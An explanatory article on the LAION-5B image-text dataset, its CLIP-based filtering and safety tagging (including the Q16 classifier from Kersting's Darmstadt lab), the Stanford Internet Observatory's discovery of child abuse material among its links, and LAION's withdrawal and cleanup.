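# Kristian Kersting's lab and LAION: the LAION-5B dataset, its withdrawal and its re-release

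## What is LAION-5B, and how is Kersting's lab tied to LAION?

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption and metadata. The German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, most prominently Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION took the list offline, then published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

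LAION is largely a volunteer network. Its members ran the LAION-5B project without pay from an open chat server, and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored it. The founders listed on LAION's *Team* page include Christoph Schuhmann, who led the project, and Jenia Jitsev, who heads a lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Kristian Kersting is a professor of computer science at TU Darmstadt, where he has a machine learning lab, and a co-director of hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence. He is not an author of LAION-5B. LAION's connection to Darmstadt is mostly through Patrick Schramowski, who was a doctoral student in Kersting's lab when he became one of LAION-5B's authors.

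### How LAION built the list

The raw data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008 and adds a new snapshot roughly every month. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe searching its metadata for images with an alt-text, a short description for people who cannot see the picture. These ready-made captions vary in quality, since some describe the image and others are lists of keywords for search engines.

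About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The team threw out captions of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes, but most removals came from a step that used CLIP.

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and turns a text into another list of the same length (512 numbers in the version LAION used). Training pulls the embedding of an image and the embedding of its own caption towards the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how well two embeddings *a* and *b* line up:

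cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two have nothing in common.

In a simplified, invented example, a photo of a red bicycle has the alt-text "red bicycle against a brick wall", and CLIP gives each an embedding of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) for the photo and (0.96, −0.28) for the text. Both embeddings have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × (−0.28) = 0.352. This is above LAION's cutoff of 0.28 for English, so LAION would keep the pair. If the alt-text had been "free shipping on all orders", its embedding might have been (0.8, −0.6). The similarity would then be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and LAION would remove the pair. For texts in all other languages, LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP and a cutoff of 0.26.

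This filter removed nearly 90% of about 50 billion images. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion have English captions, 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have captions with no clear language, often names of products or places.

The test checks only whether the words fit the picture, so a harmful image with an accurate caption passes as easily as a harmless one. The appendix to *LAION-5B* (2022) cites earlier work by Abeba Birhane and co-authors in which malicious captions even scored higher than harmless ones. LAION dealt with harmful content separately, mostly by tagging it, and one of the tagging tools came from Kersting's lab.

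### Links, not pictures

Each entry in the dataset holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and CLIP similarity, along with a few automatic scores. LAION did not keep the images it had downloaded, so anyone who wants them has to download them from the servers that host them. This takes about a week with ten machines and LAION's free download software.

If a website deletes a picture, people who download the dataset later won't get that picture, but those who already downloaded it still have their copy. Two labs that download the dataset a year apart will therefore train on different images. If LAION removes an entry from the list, the picture stays online. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote in the appendix that the content behind the links is "out of our reach".

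Besides the links, LAION released 9 terabytes of CLIP embeddings it had computed from the images, and a web page where anyone could search the collection by text or image. The dataset's creators hoped people would use the page to find and report bad content that the automatic tools had missed.

### What the dataset was for

In 2022 the companies with the strongest image-text models did not release their training data. OpenAI had released CLIP but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on, and Google had trained BASIC on 6.6 billion private pairs. The nearest public collection in size had around 100 million images. LAION wanted researchers outside a few companies to be able to train such models and examine their training data.

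To show that the data worked, the team trained its own CLIP models and compared them with OpenAI's. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark in which a model picks one of 1,000 labels for each photo, OpenAI's largest model in the comparison scored 75.6%. LAION's copy scored 72.8% after training on 400 million pairs, and 75.2% after training on the English part of LAION-5B. That is close enough to call a reproduction, although Schuhmann and colleagues found larger gaps on some other tests. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately unusual photos of household objects, the model trained on 400 million pairs scored nine points lower than OpenAI's.

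The most visible use of LAION-5B was Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a written description. Its developers trained it first on the English part of the dataset, then on a subset of high-resolution images, and then on images that another model had rated as attractive.

The LAION-5B paper advised against using the dataset outside academic research "in its current form". The datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and proper uses, said more bluntly that putting models into production on the uncurated data was "neither safe nor responsible". This advice was not binding, as LAION released the metadata under a Creative Commons licence (CC-BY-4.0) that allows commercial use. The paper also arguably weakened its own warning by citing Stable Diffusion, a model open to the general public, as evidence of the dataset's value. Katherine Crowson, who co-wrote the paper,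 had contributed to Stable Diffusion's development.

### Who did what

The paper has sixteen authors. Schramowski, the eleventh, lists LAION, TU Darmstadt and hessian.AI as his affiliations. No other author lists either Darmstadt institution.

According to his lab page, Schramowski was a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023. From 2022 he also held a research post at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), where he now leads a group. He says he studies the ethical implications of large AI models, which fits the job he took on at LAION.

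The paper's appendix lists each author's contributions. Schramowski "helped with NSFW and otherwise inappropriate content tagging" (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means pornographic or sexualised images) and wrote the passages about the tagging and the paper's "ethical and social content". Schuhmann built the prototype of the safety model, Romain Beaumont ran the safety tags over the dataset, and Jitsev and Ludwig Schmidt also contributed to the ethical discussion. The appendix does not list Schramowski as contributing to the crawling or the CLIP filtering. Hesse's state science ministry supported him through a research cluster called "The Third Wave of AI", according to the acknowledgements.

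The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) lists it as one of the year's two Outstanding Datasets and Benchmarks papers. According to the paper's authors, the conference's ethics reviewers found no serious ethical issues. The University of Washington's human-subjects office had told them that the work did not need its review, since the data were public and the researchers did not intervene with the people in the pictures.

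### The two letters to the European Parliament

In 2023, LAION wrote two open letters to the European Parliament about the European Union's AI Act, and both Kersting and Schramowski signed on as supporters.

The first, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), came out on 28 April, while Parliament was settling its position on the draft law. A few days later, Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) pointed out that neither the European Commission's proposal nor the member states' version had treated open-source AI as a separate category. LAION worried that rules written with large companies in mind would also apply to universities and volunteers who give their models away.

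LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* made three requests:

- Open-source research should be able to comply with the Act, with exemptions where a rule was really meant for closed models sold as a service.
- Duties should depend on a model's actual risk, and Parliament should rethink the term "general purpose AI", which LAION found vague.
- The EU should build public supercomputing facilities where researchers could study large open models under public oversight.

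LAION argued that when a system's data, model and working methods are public, researchers and authorities can audit it, spot risks and prepare countermeasures. It called this "safety through transparency". Other arguments for openness concerned competition (small firms can build on open models), data protection (an organisation can adapt an open model without handing private data to a supplier) and Europe's dependence on foreign companies.

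LAION published the second letter, which went further than the first, on 21 September with the post *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023). LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act* describes open models as "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts" because a larger community can find and fix their flaws, and gives the open-source operating system Linux as an example. LAION now asked for a law that clearly favours open models, gives firms incentives to release their base models while keeping the specialised versions proprietary, and regulates applications rather than the underlying models. Its new arguments included scientific reproducibility and the energy saved by not training the same model twice. The supporters from Darmstadt included Kersting and Schramowski, as well as Mira Mezini, the other co-director of hessian.AI, and Wolfgang Stille, its chief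 technical officer.

The April claim that outsiders can inspect what they can see is modest and hard to dispute. "Inherently safer" is a much bigger claim, and the letter's only evidence for it is the comparison with Linux. That comparison is shaky for models and datasets. When someone finds a hole in Linux, the maintainers ship a fix and most machines install it. Copies of a dataset have no such update mechanism, and the fact that people can inspect 5.85 billion links doesn't mean anyone has. LAION-5B tested the argument less than three months later.

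Under the final AI Act, providers of open-source general-purpose models need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Unless the model poses a "systemic risk", they don't have to draw up the technical documentation that other providers must give to regulators and to firms building on their models. The 2026 amendment did not change the chapter containing these rules, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from a technology trade association.

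### LeoLM and later joint work

A week after the second letter, LAION released a language model it had trained on hessian.AI's new supercomputer, 42. Plüster (2023), in *LeoLM*, explains that open language models of the time had been trained almost entirely on English, so the team took Llama-2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of mainly English text, and continued its training on 65 billion tokens of German web text. Such training can make a model lose earlier abilities, but scores on English benchmarks fell only slightly, and scores on the team's German translations of them rose. Like Llama-2, the chat version remained weak at mathematics and coding.

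Both Darmstadt researchers had their usual roles in LeoLM. Schramowski supervised the project with Schuhmann and Jitsev, and Plüster lists him under LAION as well as hessian.AI and DFKI. Kersting is thanked as one of the people at hessian.AI who provided the computing time. LAION's current team page lists neither Schramowski nor Kersting.

In 2025 Kersting became a co-author of papers presenting LAION datasets for recognising emotions, together with Felix Friedrich and Maurice Kraus, both then at TU Darmstadt. Schramowski is not an author of these papers. The first two avoid scraping for their new datasets. For *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), the team used image generators to produce more than 200,000 artificial faces showing 40 emotions and checked them by hand for harmful content, which nobody could do with billions of links. *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk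 and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to speech, with over 4,500 hours of synthetic voices, partly because recordings of real people in shame or grief raise privacy concerns and are hard to collect ethically.

The most recent joint paper, *VoiceNet* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026), returns to recordings of real people. Three psychology experts judged which emotions they heard in 3,944 clips of openly licensed speech. They agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.086 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a model's score on this benchmark should be interpreted cautiously.

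## How did the safety tags work, and what did they leave in?

LAION used three tools to deal with harmful images. A filter deleted suspected illegal images before release. An NSFW classifier then scored every remaining entry for pornographic or sexualised content, and Q16, a classifier from Kersting's lab, checked for other offensive or disturbing images, but neither classifier removed anything.

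| Tool | What it looked for | What LAION did with a match | In the published files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal filter | Suspected illegal images, including CSAM | Deleted the entry | No |
| NSFW score | Pornographic or sexualised images | Kept the entry and attached a score from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Q16 | Offensive or disturbing images | Kept the entry | No, only a summary in the paper |

### The removal filter

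LAION had developed the filter for LAION-400M, a smaller dataset of 413 million pairs that it released in August 2021. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, describes the procedure, which reuses the CLIP embeddings from the caption test:

1. LAION computed embeddings for a list of category words, some harmless ("landscape", "selfie") and some sexual, and found the two categories closest to each image.
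2. If both were sexual, the image got the tag "NSFW". If only one was, the tag was "UNSURE", and otherwise it was "UNLIKELY".
3. Among entries tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE", LAION deleted those with words related to children in the caption.
4. It then compared the images with categories related to minors, and deleted an entry if one of these was among the two closest.
5. It repeated the check with animal categories.

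The filter classified images by general resemblance, and none of these steps compared them with lists of known CSAM. The checks for minors covered only images that the first two steps had flagged, so they missed explicit images tagged "UNLIKELY".

Schuhmann described the filter as very conservative and said it had deleted many harmless images. But when LAION hand-labelled a sample of 3,456 entries from the finished dataset, after the deletions, 12 images were explicit, and the tagger had caught only 4 of them. It had also flagged 73 harmless images. Twelve explicit images are too few for a reliable rate, but if the sample was typical, LAION-400M held about 1.4 million of them, most untagged. Schuhmann concluded that explicit content was rare enough "to make this not an issue".

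Schuhmann and colleagues describe the removal of illegal content from LAION-5B in one sentence, without an error rate or a count of deletions. When LAION defended its filters in December 2023, it referred readers back to the 2021 procedure.

### The 2021 audit

In September 2021, within weeks of LAION-400M's release, three outside researchers typed harmless everyday words into its search page and got pornography, including scenes of sexual violence (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe 2021, *Multimodal datasets*).

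The search software might have been at fault, so they also examined the metadata. They collected every entry with one of three ordinary words in its caption, about 89,000 in total. About 25,000 of these also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. LAION's tagger had marked 59% of that group as "UNLIKELY" and only 5% as "NSFW".

This test is crude because some words on Birhane and colleagues' list of sexual terms have innocent uses, and they also found harmless pictures with obscene captions. The tagger's real miss rate was therefore probably lower than the test suggests. Still, a tag that disagrees with the caption this often is a poor basis for deciding which images to check for CSAM. Birhane and colleagues recommended filters that look at image and text together.

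The LAION-5B paper cites the audit as a reason for its improved tagging, but LAION later said the CSAM filter was still the one from August 2021.

### The NSFW score

The team wanted all its tools to be open source, so it trained its own classifier instead of using a commercial one. It gathered about 682,000 training images in five classes: neutral (369,507), porn (207,969), drawing (39,026), "sexy" (37,914) and "hentai", which is drawn pornography (28,134). Most came from LAION-400M, where the team picked images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords for each class, so many of the training labels were CLIP predictions.

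The team did check the test set by hand, with 1,000 images per class. Counting porn, "sexy" and hentai as explicit and the rest as harmless, Schuhmann and colleagues report that the classifier caught 96.45% of explicit images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of harmless ones. Out of a million explicit images, it would miss

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9645) = 35,500.

These often-quoted figures describe an earlier classifier that worked on the images themselves, not the one that produced the scores in the dataset. The team replaced it with a small neural network that takes as input the CLIP embedding LAION had to compute for each image anyway. In LAION's release announcement for the dataset, Beaumont (2022) reports that the replacement was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. That figure counts missed explicit images and false alarms together, so if half the test images were explicit, the share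 it caught could be anywhere from 92% to 100%.

The published score, called *p_unsafe*, is the network's estimated probability that an image is explicit. Roughly 180 million entries, about 3% of LAION-5B, score above 0.5. If the earlier classifier had raised false alarms as often on the web as in its test, it would have wrongly flagged more entries than that, so its error rates are a poor guide to the final scores.

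The score also doesn't indicate the age of anyone pictured. A legal pornographic image and a CSAM image can both score 0.99. The legal image would stay in the dataset, and so would the CSAM image unless the removal filter had caught it.

### Q16

Q16 is named after Question 16 of the standard datasheet, which asks whether a dataset contains material that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Nobody can check millions of images by hand, so *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) uses CLIP to flag images that may be offensive and leaves the final judgement to people.

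The Darmstadt team took its examples from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a collection of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people in the United States and at the University of Melbourne had rated by how morally good or bad they were. The team used the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as examples of inappropriate content and the 712 above 3.5 as counterexamples, and left out the 1,267 in between.

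CLIP can compare an image with any sentence, so a simple classifier needs only two sentences, such as "This image is about something negative" and the same sentence with "positive". Q16 starts by turning sentences like these into embeddings. Training then adjusts the numbers in the two embeddings until they separate the bad SMID images from the good ones as well as possible, while CLIP itself stays unchanged. The adjusted embeddings, called "learned prompts", no longer correspond to any readable sentence.

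Q16 classifies a new image by computing the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each learned prompt, the same measure LAION's caption test used to compare an image with its text. It assigns the image to the more similar prompt. For example, with made-up similarities of 0.27 to the negative prompt and 0.22 to the positive one, Q16 would flag the image.

The best version of Q16 correctly classified 96.30% of the SMID images tested, with a tenth of the images always held back from training. Conventional image classifiers reached 78% to 85%. Q16 needed only 60 training images to exceed 90%. But the test used only images whose average rating was clearly good or bad, leaving out the middling 43% of SMID, which would be hardest to classify.

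In the documentation step, a captioning model describes each flagged image, and the most frequent words go into word clouds for the dataset's creators to check. The team tried this on ImageNet, where Q16 flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million images. Gas masks, guillotines and revolvers led the list of flagged images, which also included several hundred ticks and spiders. Q16 also found Nazi symbols and violent, misogynistic scenes, some of which an earlier manual survey had missed. Since people disagree about what is offensive, Schramowski and colleagues advised against simply deleting what Q16 flags.

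They did not build Q16 to find CSAM. They started from a legal definition of "offending materials" that includes illegal content, but adopted only the part about abusive, indecent, obscene or otherwise offensive material. The training images wouldn't have helped Q16 recognize CSAM much either, since SMID contains almost no sexual content, as Helff, Friedrich and colleagues noted in *LlavaGuard* (2024), a later paper from the same lab. Q16 can flag a CSAM image because it looks disturbing, but its label doesn't distinguish that image from a picture of a guillotine.

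For LAION-5B, the team ran Q16 on the English part and published a word cloud, this time made from the websites' own captions. Pornography, weapons, violence and racism were among the main themes. Halloween costumes and film stills also appeared.

LAION did not release Q16 scores for individual entries. According to the paper's abstract, the release includes scores for "toxic content", but the only scores among the published fields are for NSFW content and watermarks. Visitors to LAION's search page could switch a Q16 filter on or off, according to the paper, but anyone who downloaded the dataset to train a model had to run Q16 themselves. They could do this because the code and the CLIP embeddings were public, but it was extra work that the NSFW score didn't require.

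### Why LAION kept the images it had tagged

Schuhmann and colleagues gave several reasons for tagging offensive images instead of deleting them. Automatic filters miss some offensive images and flag some harmless ones, and cultures differ over what is offensive. Researchers who study harmful content or build better filters need examples of it. Tags also let users decide what to leave out for a given task. The team asked developers to state which tagged images they had used.

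These are decent reasons for keeping a picture of a gun in a research collection, but weaker ones for keeping it in a list that anyone could download and use commercially, because the tags protect nobody unless the next developer applies them. One of LAION's own contributors removed entries tagged as NSFW before retraining GLIDE, an OpenAI image generator. Stable Diffusion's developers chose to keep the tagged content in the training data and released the model to the public, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022).

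Keeping explicit images also left the removal filter as the only safeguard against CSAM, and the filter was the part LAION had tested least. If LAION had deleted everything with a high NSFW score, it would probably also have removed many of the CSAM images that got past the filter.

The paper asked users to report anything the tools had missed to a public repository. LAION's page there (2022) lists one finding, that cats are the most common animal in the dataset. The page isn't a full record of complaints, because people could also use a removal form on LAION's website, but it suggests that few people reported problems in the repository.

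As far as Schuhmann and colleagues' account shows, the two ethics reviews didn't test the filters either. The University of Washington's exemption from human-subjects review didn't depend on what the links lead to, and the datasheet includes the conference reviewers' favourable conclusion but not what they examined. Schuhmann and colleagues also acknowledge in the datasheet that nobody notified the people in the pictures. They inferred consent from websites having allowed crawlers, but admitted that the people shown might never have agreed to the upload.

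### Later tools from the lab

Schramowski and Kersting then worked on models trained on such data. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion, changes how Stable Diffusion generates an image, without retraining it. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the difference between its noise predictions with and without the user's prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a noise prediction for a list of 20 unwanted concepts, such as violence and nudity, and steers the image away from them wherever the prompt would lead towards them. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on 4,703 prompts from real users and report that it suppressed inappropriate content without harming image quality.

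They also traced one bias from the dataset into the model. For neutral phrases that each named one of 50 countries, an average of 22% of the closest images in LAION's English subset showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was 90%. With the same phrases as prompts, Stable Diffusion produced nudes 35% of the time on average and more than 75% of the time for Japan. Safe Latent Diffusion can counteract this bias, but it relies on the model having learned about unwanted concepts from unfiltered data, and anyone running an open model can leave it off. Newer papers on image generators, such as *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (2024) and *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), still cite both Safe Latent Diffusion and Q16.

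LlavaGuard is closer to a successor to Q16. The model takes an image and a written policy, and returns a rating (safe or unsafe), one of nine categories and a short explanation. A user can change the policy, for example to allow pictures of cannabis where it is legal. In the 2025 version, the larger model reached 90.8% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images), against 72.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lab labelled the test images under its own policy, which favours its own model, and GPT-4o is now an old model. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, it flagged about 20,000 images as unsafe, half as many as Q16, which had often flagged harmless pictures of weapons.

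LlavaGuard's smaller model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, checking all of LAION-5B would take about 14 years on one processor, or seven weeks on a hundred, provided the images were still online. None of LlavaGuard's nine default categories is specific to CSAM.

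## What did the Stanford Internet Observatory find, and how?

LAION withdrew LAION-5B because of a study by David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, an institute that researches harm from online technology. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for CSAM and examined how much such images might have affected the models trained on it. He published the study on 20 December 2023, a day after LAION took the dataset offline.

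### The tip and the law

Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, alerted Thiel to a LAION-5B entry he had found whose caption seemed to describe child abuse, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the person who sent the tip had been unable to get anyone to act on it. Thiel started work in about September 2023. The first sample he tested contained no known CSAM, but it left him wondering how anyone could check the dataset properly.

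Opening the suspicious links to check them was illegal. In the United States it is a federal crime to search for, view or possess CSAM, and most research institutions have no exemption. As a result, people in the field had shared anecdotes about bad captions for some time, but no one had established what the links led to. Canadian law allows the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) to examine such images, so Thiel designed a procedure in which C3P examined them and his own team never viewed any.

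### From suspicious entries to confirmed ones

Thiel began with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known CSAM. His team sent it web addresses, and it fetched the images. By default the service accepted about five addresses a second. Checking all 5.85 billion entries at that rate would have taken 37 years, so Thiel started with those most likely to be illegal, judging mainly by LAION's NSFW score and partly by captions.

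Thiel passed the matches to C3P, whose staff confirmed some, rejected false alarms, and set aside cases in which they could not tell the person's age. He then used the confirmed images as starting points for a wider search, so any false match left among them would have led him to search for similar, irrelevant images.

The wider search used the CLIP embeddings of LAION's images. A nearest-neighbour search starts from one image and finds the entries with the most similar embeddings, usually pictures with a similar theme. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the non-English part of the dataset. Starting from 27 matches, Thiel found 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, or 4.5%, bringing the segment's total to 115. The 88 included only 43 different images, some repeated up to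 eight times.

PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already reported. To look for unreported ones, Thiel ran unmatched candidates through a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM, from the American child-safety organisation Thorn. He sent the highest-scoring images to C3P. Finally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for CSAM reports, gave him access to its cryptographic hashes of known images.

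### Why he needed two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the exact contents of a file. If someone resizes a picture or saves it again at lower quality, the code changes completely. Two files with the same hash are therefore almost certainly identical, but comparing hashes misses every altered copy.

A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. A simple version would shrink the image to a small grid and record which squares are brighter than average. A smaller copy of the same photo gives almost the same pattern, so the two hashes still match. PhotoDNA is more elaborate, but it tolerates small changes for the same reason. This tolerance occasionally causes false matches, which is one reason Thiel wanted C3P to check the results.

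PhotoDNA has to fetch an image to check it, so it can't check an image whose link is dead. In the post announcing the cleaned dataset, LAION (2024) explains that it had cryptographic hashes of its images from early 2023, to protect against people swapping the pictures behind the links. Thiel could compare these hashes with NCMEC's list without fetching anything, so he could recognise images that had since gone offline. He called this "not the most desirable way to do it", but at the scale of LAION-5B even exact matching found a number of known images.

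### What the totals mean

Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. These figures count dataset entries, so the number of different images is lower. The other 2,218 entries were neither confirmed nor cleared. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that C3P confirmed matches "where possible". LAION describes the 1,008 as links that still worked in December 2023, so many of the others may have been dead. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, gives a third figure, at least 1,679, without explaining how it relates to the other two.

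About one in 5.8 million entries was validated as CSAM. Thiel considered his count a significant underestimate, because lists of known CSAM are incomplete and the NSFW scores that guided his search are imperfect. About 30% of the links he checked were also dead. If dead links had led to CSAM as often as live ones, including them would make the number 1.43 times as high (1 / 0.7). Thiel thought CSAM was more likely than other content to have disappeared, which would raise the number further.

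Thiel guessed, from a "gut feeling", that the real total was two to five times what he had found. That would be roughly 6,500 to 16,000 entries if he was multiplying the suspected count, or 2,000 to 5,000 if he was multiplying the validated count. In his report, he wrote more firmly that having a copy of LAION-5B with the images downloaded in late 2023 "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". The validated count alone doesn't establish "thousands", so the claim depends on most of the suspected entries being illegal or on the undercount being large.

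### LAION had already scored most of them as explicit

Most of the CSAM that Thiel found had an NSFW score above 0.9, meaning that LAION's classifier had rated the images as almost certainly explicit. LAION had published its entries for these images with the scores included.

Thiel searched mainly among samples with high scores, so he was bound to find most of his matches there. LAION's 2024 check is a somewhat better test because it compared hashes across the dataset whatever the score, although some of those hashes came from Thiel's finds. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of matches scored above 0.99. It gives the minimum as 0.95, which can't be quite right, since LAION mentions in the same post that 92 of Thiel's samples scored below 0.95.

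The pattern therefore looks real, though less consistent than LAION's summary suggests. A developer who had dropped everything above 0.9 would have avoided most but not all of the known CSAM. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of LAION-5B's 12.8-billion-entry successor CommonPool, notes that LAION's classifier had failed to tag some of the images. It estimates that about 130 million CommonPool entries from websites classed as NSFW had passed the NSFW filter. It concludes that neural-network filters cannot guarantee the removal of CSAM, however often developers update them.

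### What the study claimed about Stable Diffusion

Researchers had assumed that image generators could produce abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Thiel's discovery raised the possibility that the models had also learned from images of real abuse.

He wrote in his report that the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean it "drastically influences" a model's output beyond that ability to combine concepts, but that it "likely does still exert influence". He worried most about repeated images, because a model is more likely to reproduce images that recur in its training data, which could include the likeness of a particular victim.

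The methods he lists examine only the dataset. Without testing a model, for example by training one copy with the images and one without, the study couldn't measure how large the influence was. Some press coverage went further. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, stated as fact that the images had made it easier for AI systems to produce such material.

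Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a "filtered subset" of LAION-5B, and that another company, RunwayML, had released the early version that Thiel criticised most. But Stable Diffusion's developers had filtered for resolution and attractiveness, and Thiel said that the first models had still been trained on images LAION rated as explicit. He blamed the inclusion of those images, together with ordinary pictures of children, for the early models' ability to produce CSAM.

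Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on the early version unless they had safeguards, and that anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B delete it or have it cleaned. The recommendation on models came late, because many people already had the early version on their own computers. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology.

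### The quarrel over the filters

Thiel's main criticism was that LAION had not consulted a child-safety organisation. He told Hendrix that with such help LAION could have removed "100% of all known samples" while assembling the dataset. LAION had instead relied on CLIP and a list of keywords, some of which "did not make a ton of sense" to him. One keyword was a term for a legal concept that an image model doesn't really learn, and people who post such material would avoid the term anyway. In *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023), he said the builders seemed to be AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. He credited them for the NSFW scores, which had helped his own search.

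The basic criticism is hard to rebut, because LAION's software had downloaded every image to compute its embedding, and that was the ideal time to compare it with lists of known CSAM. But "100%" is too optimistic. Exact hashes would have missed altered copies, and perceptual hashing of billions of images would have needed far more capacity than PhotoDNA's default limit allowed. Thiel himself said in the same interview that a more thorough check would depend on some organisation providing the computing power.

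In its statement of 19 December, LAION defended its "rigorous filters", stressed that it distributed only links, and said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British counterpart of C3P, to find illegal content. It invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters. LAION did not explain in the statement how the images had got through, nor did it answer Jones's further questions. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, also put the responsibility on LAION, telling O'Brien and Hadero that it was LAION's job to check the material before using it.

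### Earlier warnings

LAION had known of the risk for at least two years. In 2021 a researcher asked on its public Discord server how it dealt with illegal material. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, answered that the team had tried to remove such images, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out". He also guessed that distributing links to them could be illegal.

In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the dataset. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but the team had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Champandard found the seven-month delay "highly questionable". Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

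After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none. That may well have been true, but the law prevented most people from looking properly, so finding none was weak evidence that the dataset was clean.

Two accounts of LAION-5B's peer review at NeurIPS are difficult to reconcile. The dataset's creators reported that the ethics reviewers had found no serious issues. Gupta writes that the reviews raised severe concerns about harmful and copyrighted material, and that the ethics reviewers recommended acceptance after acknowledging that the dataset would circulate anyway.

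### The withdrawal and the complaint about notice

On 19 December 2023 LAION took down LAION-5B, the older LAION-400M and the derived datasets it knew of, and urged users to delete their copies or clean them. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law also required the immediate deletion of CSAM. The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators* reported that LAION called the withdrawal temporary and hoped to finish its review in the second half of January. The review took until the end of August.

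LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, and argued that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months. Security researchers normally warn an organisation privately first, so that it can fix a problem before the public hears about it. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand, and said he had not intended the study as "some kind of gotcha". Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the report. This is compatible with LAION's account, since a journalist could have supplied the copy.

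LAION has a fair point that an earlier warning could have taken the links out of circulation sooner, since it withdrew the dataset within a day of hearing about the study. Stanford had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which could get the images removed, but this left the links in the dataset. However, LAION acted this quickly when the press was about to publish, whereas the user's report on Hugging Face had waited seven months.

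### No public response from Darmstadt

Kersting, Schramowski, TU Darmstadt and hessian.AI do not appear to have responded publicly to the Stanford study. LAION's statement of 19 December lists no individual authors, so it is unclear whether Schramowski contributed to it.

On 1 December 2025, both men appeared as experts in a documentary by the German broadcaster ARD about AI-generated abuse imagery and explained how developers can keep models from producing it. The institute's announcement, *hessian.AI researchers featured in ARD documentary on safe AI systems*, gives LlavaGuard as an example of such a safeguard and does not mention LAION-5B.

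## How was the dataset cleaned, and did its openness help?

LAION cleaned the dataset between February and August 2024 without opening any of the suspicious links. It obtained lists of cryptographic hashes of known CSAM, compared them with hashes of the images in LAION-5B, and deleted every entry that matched.

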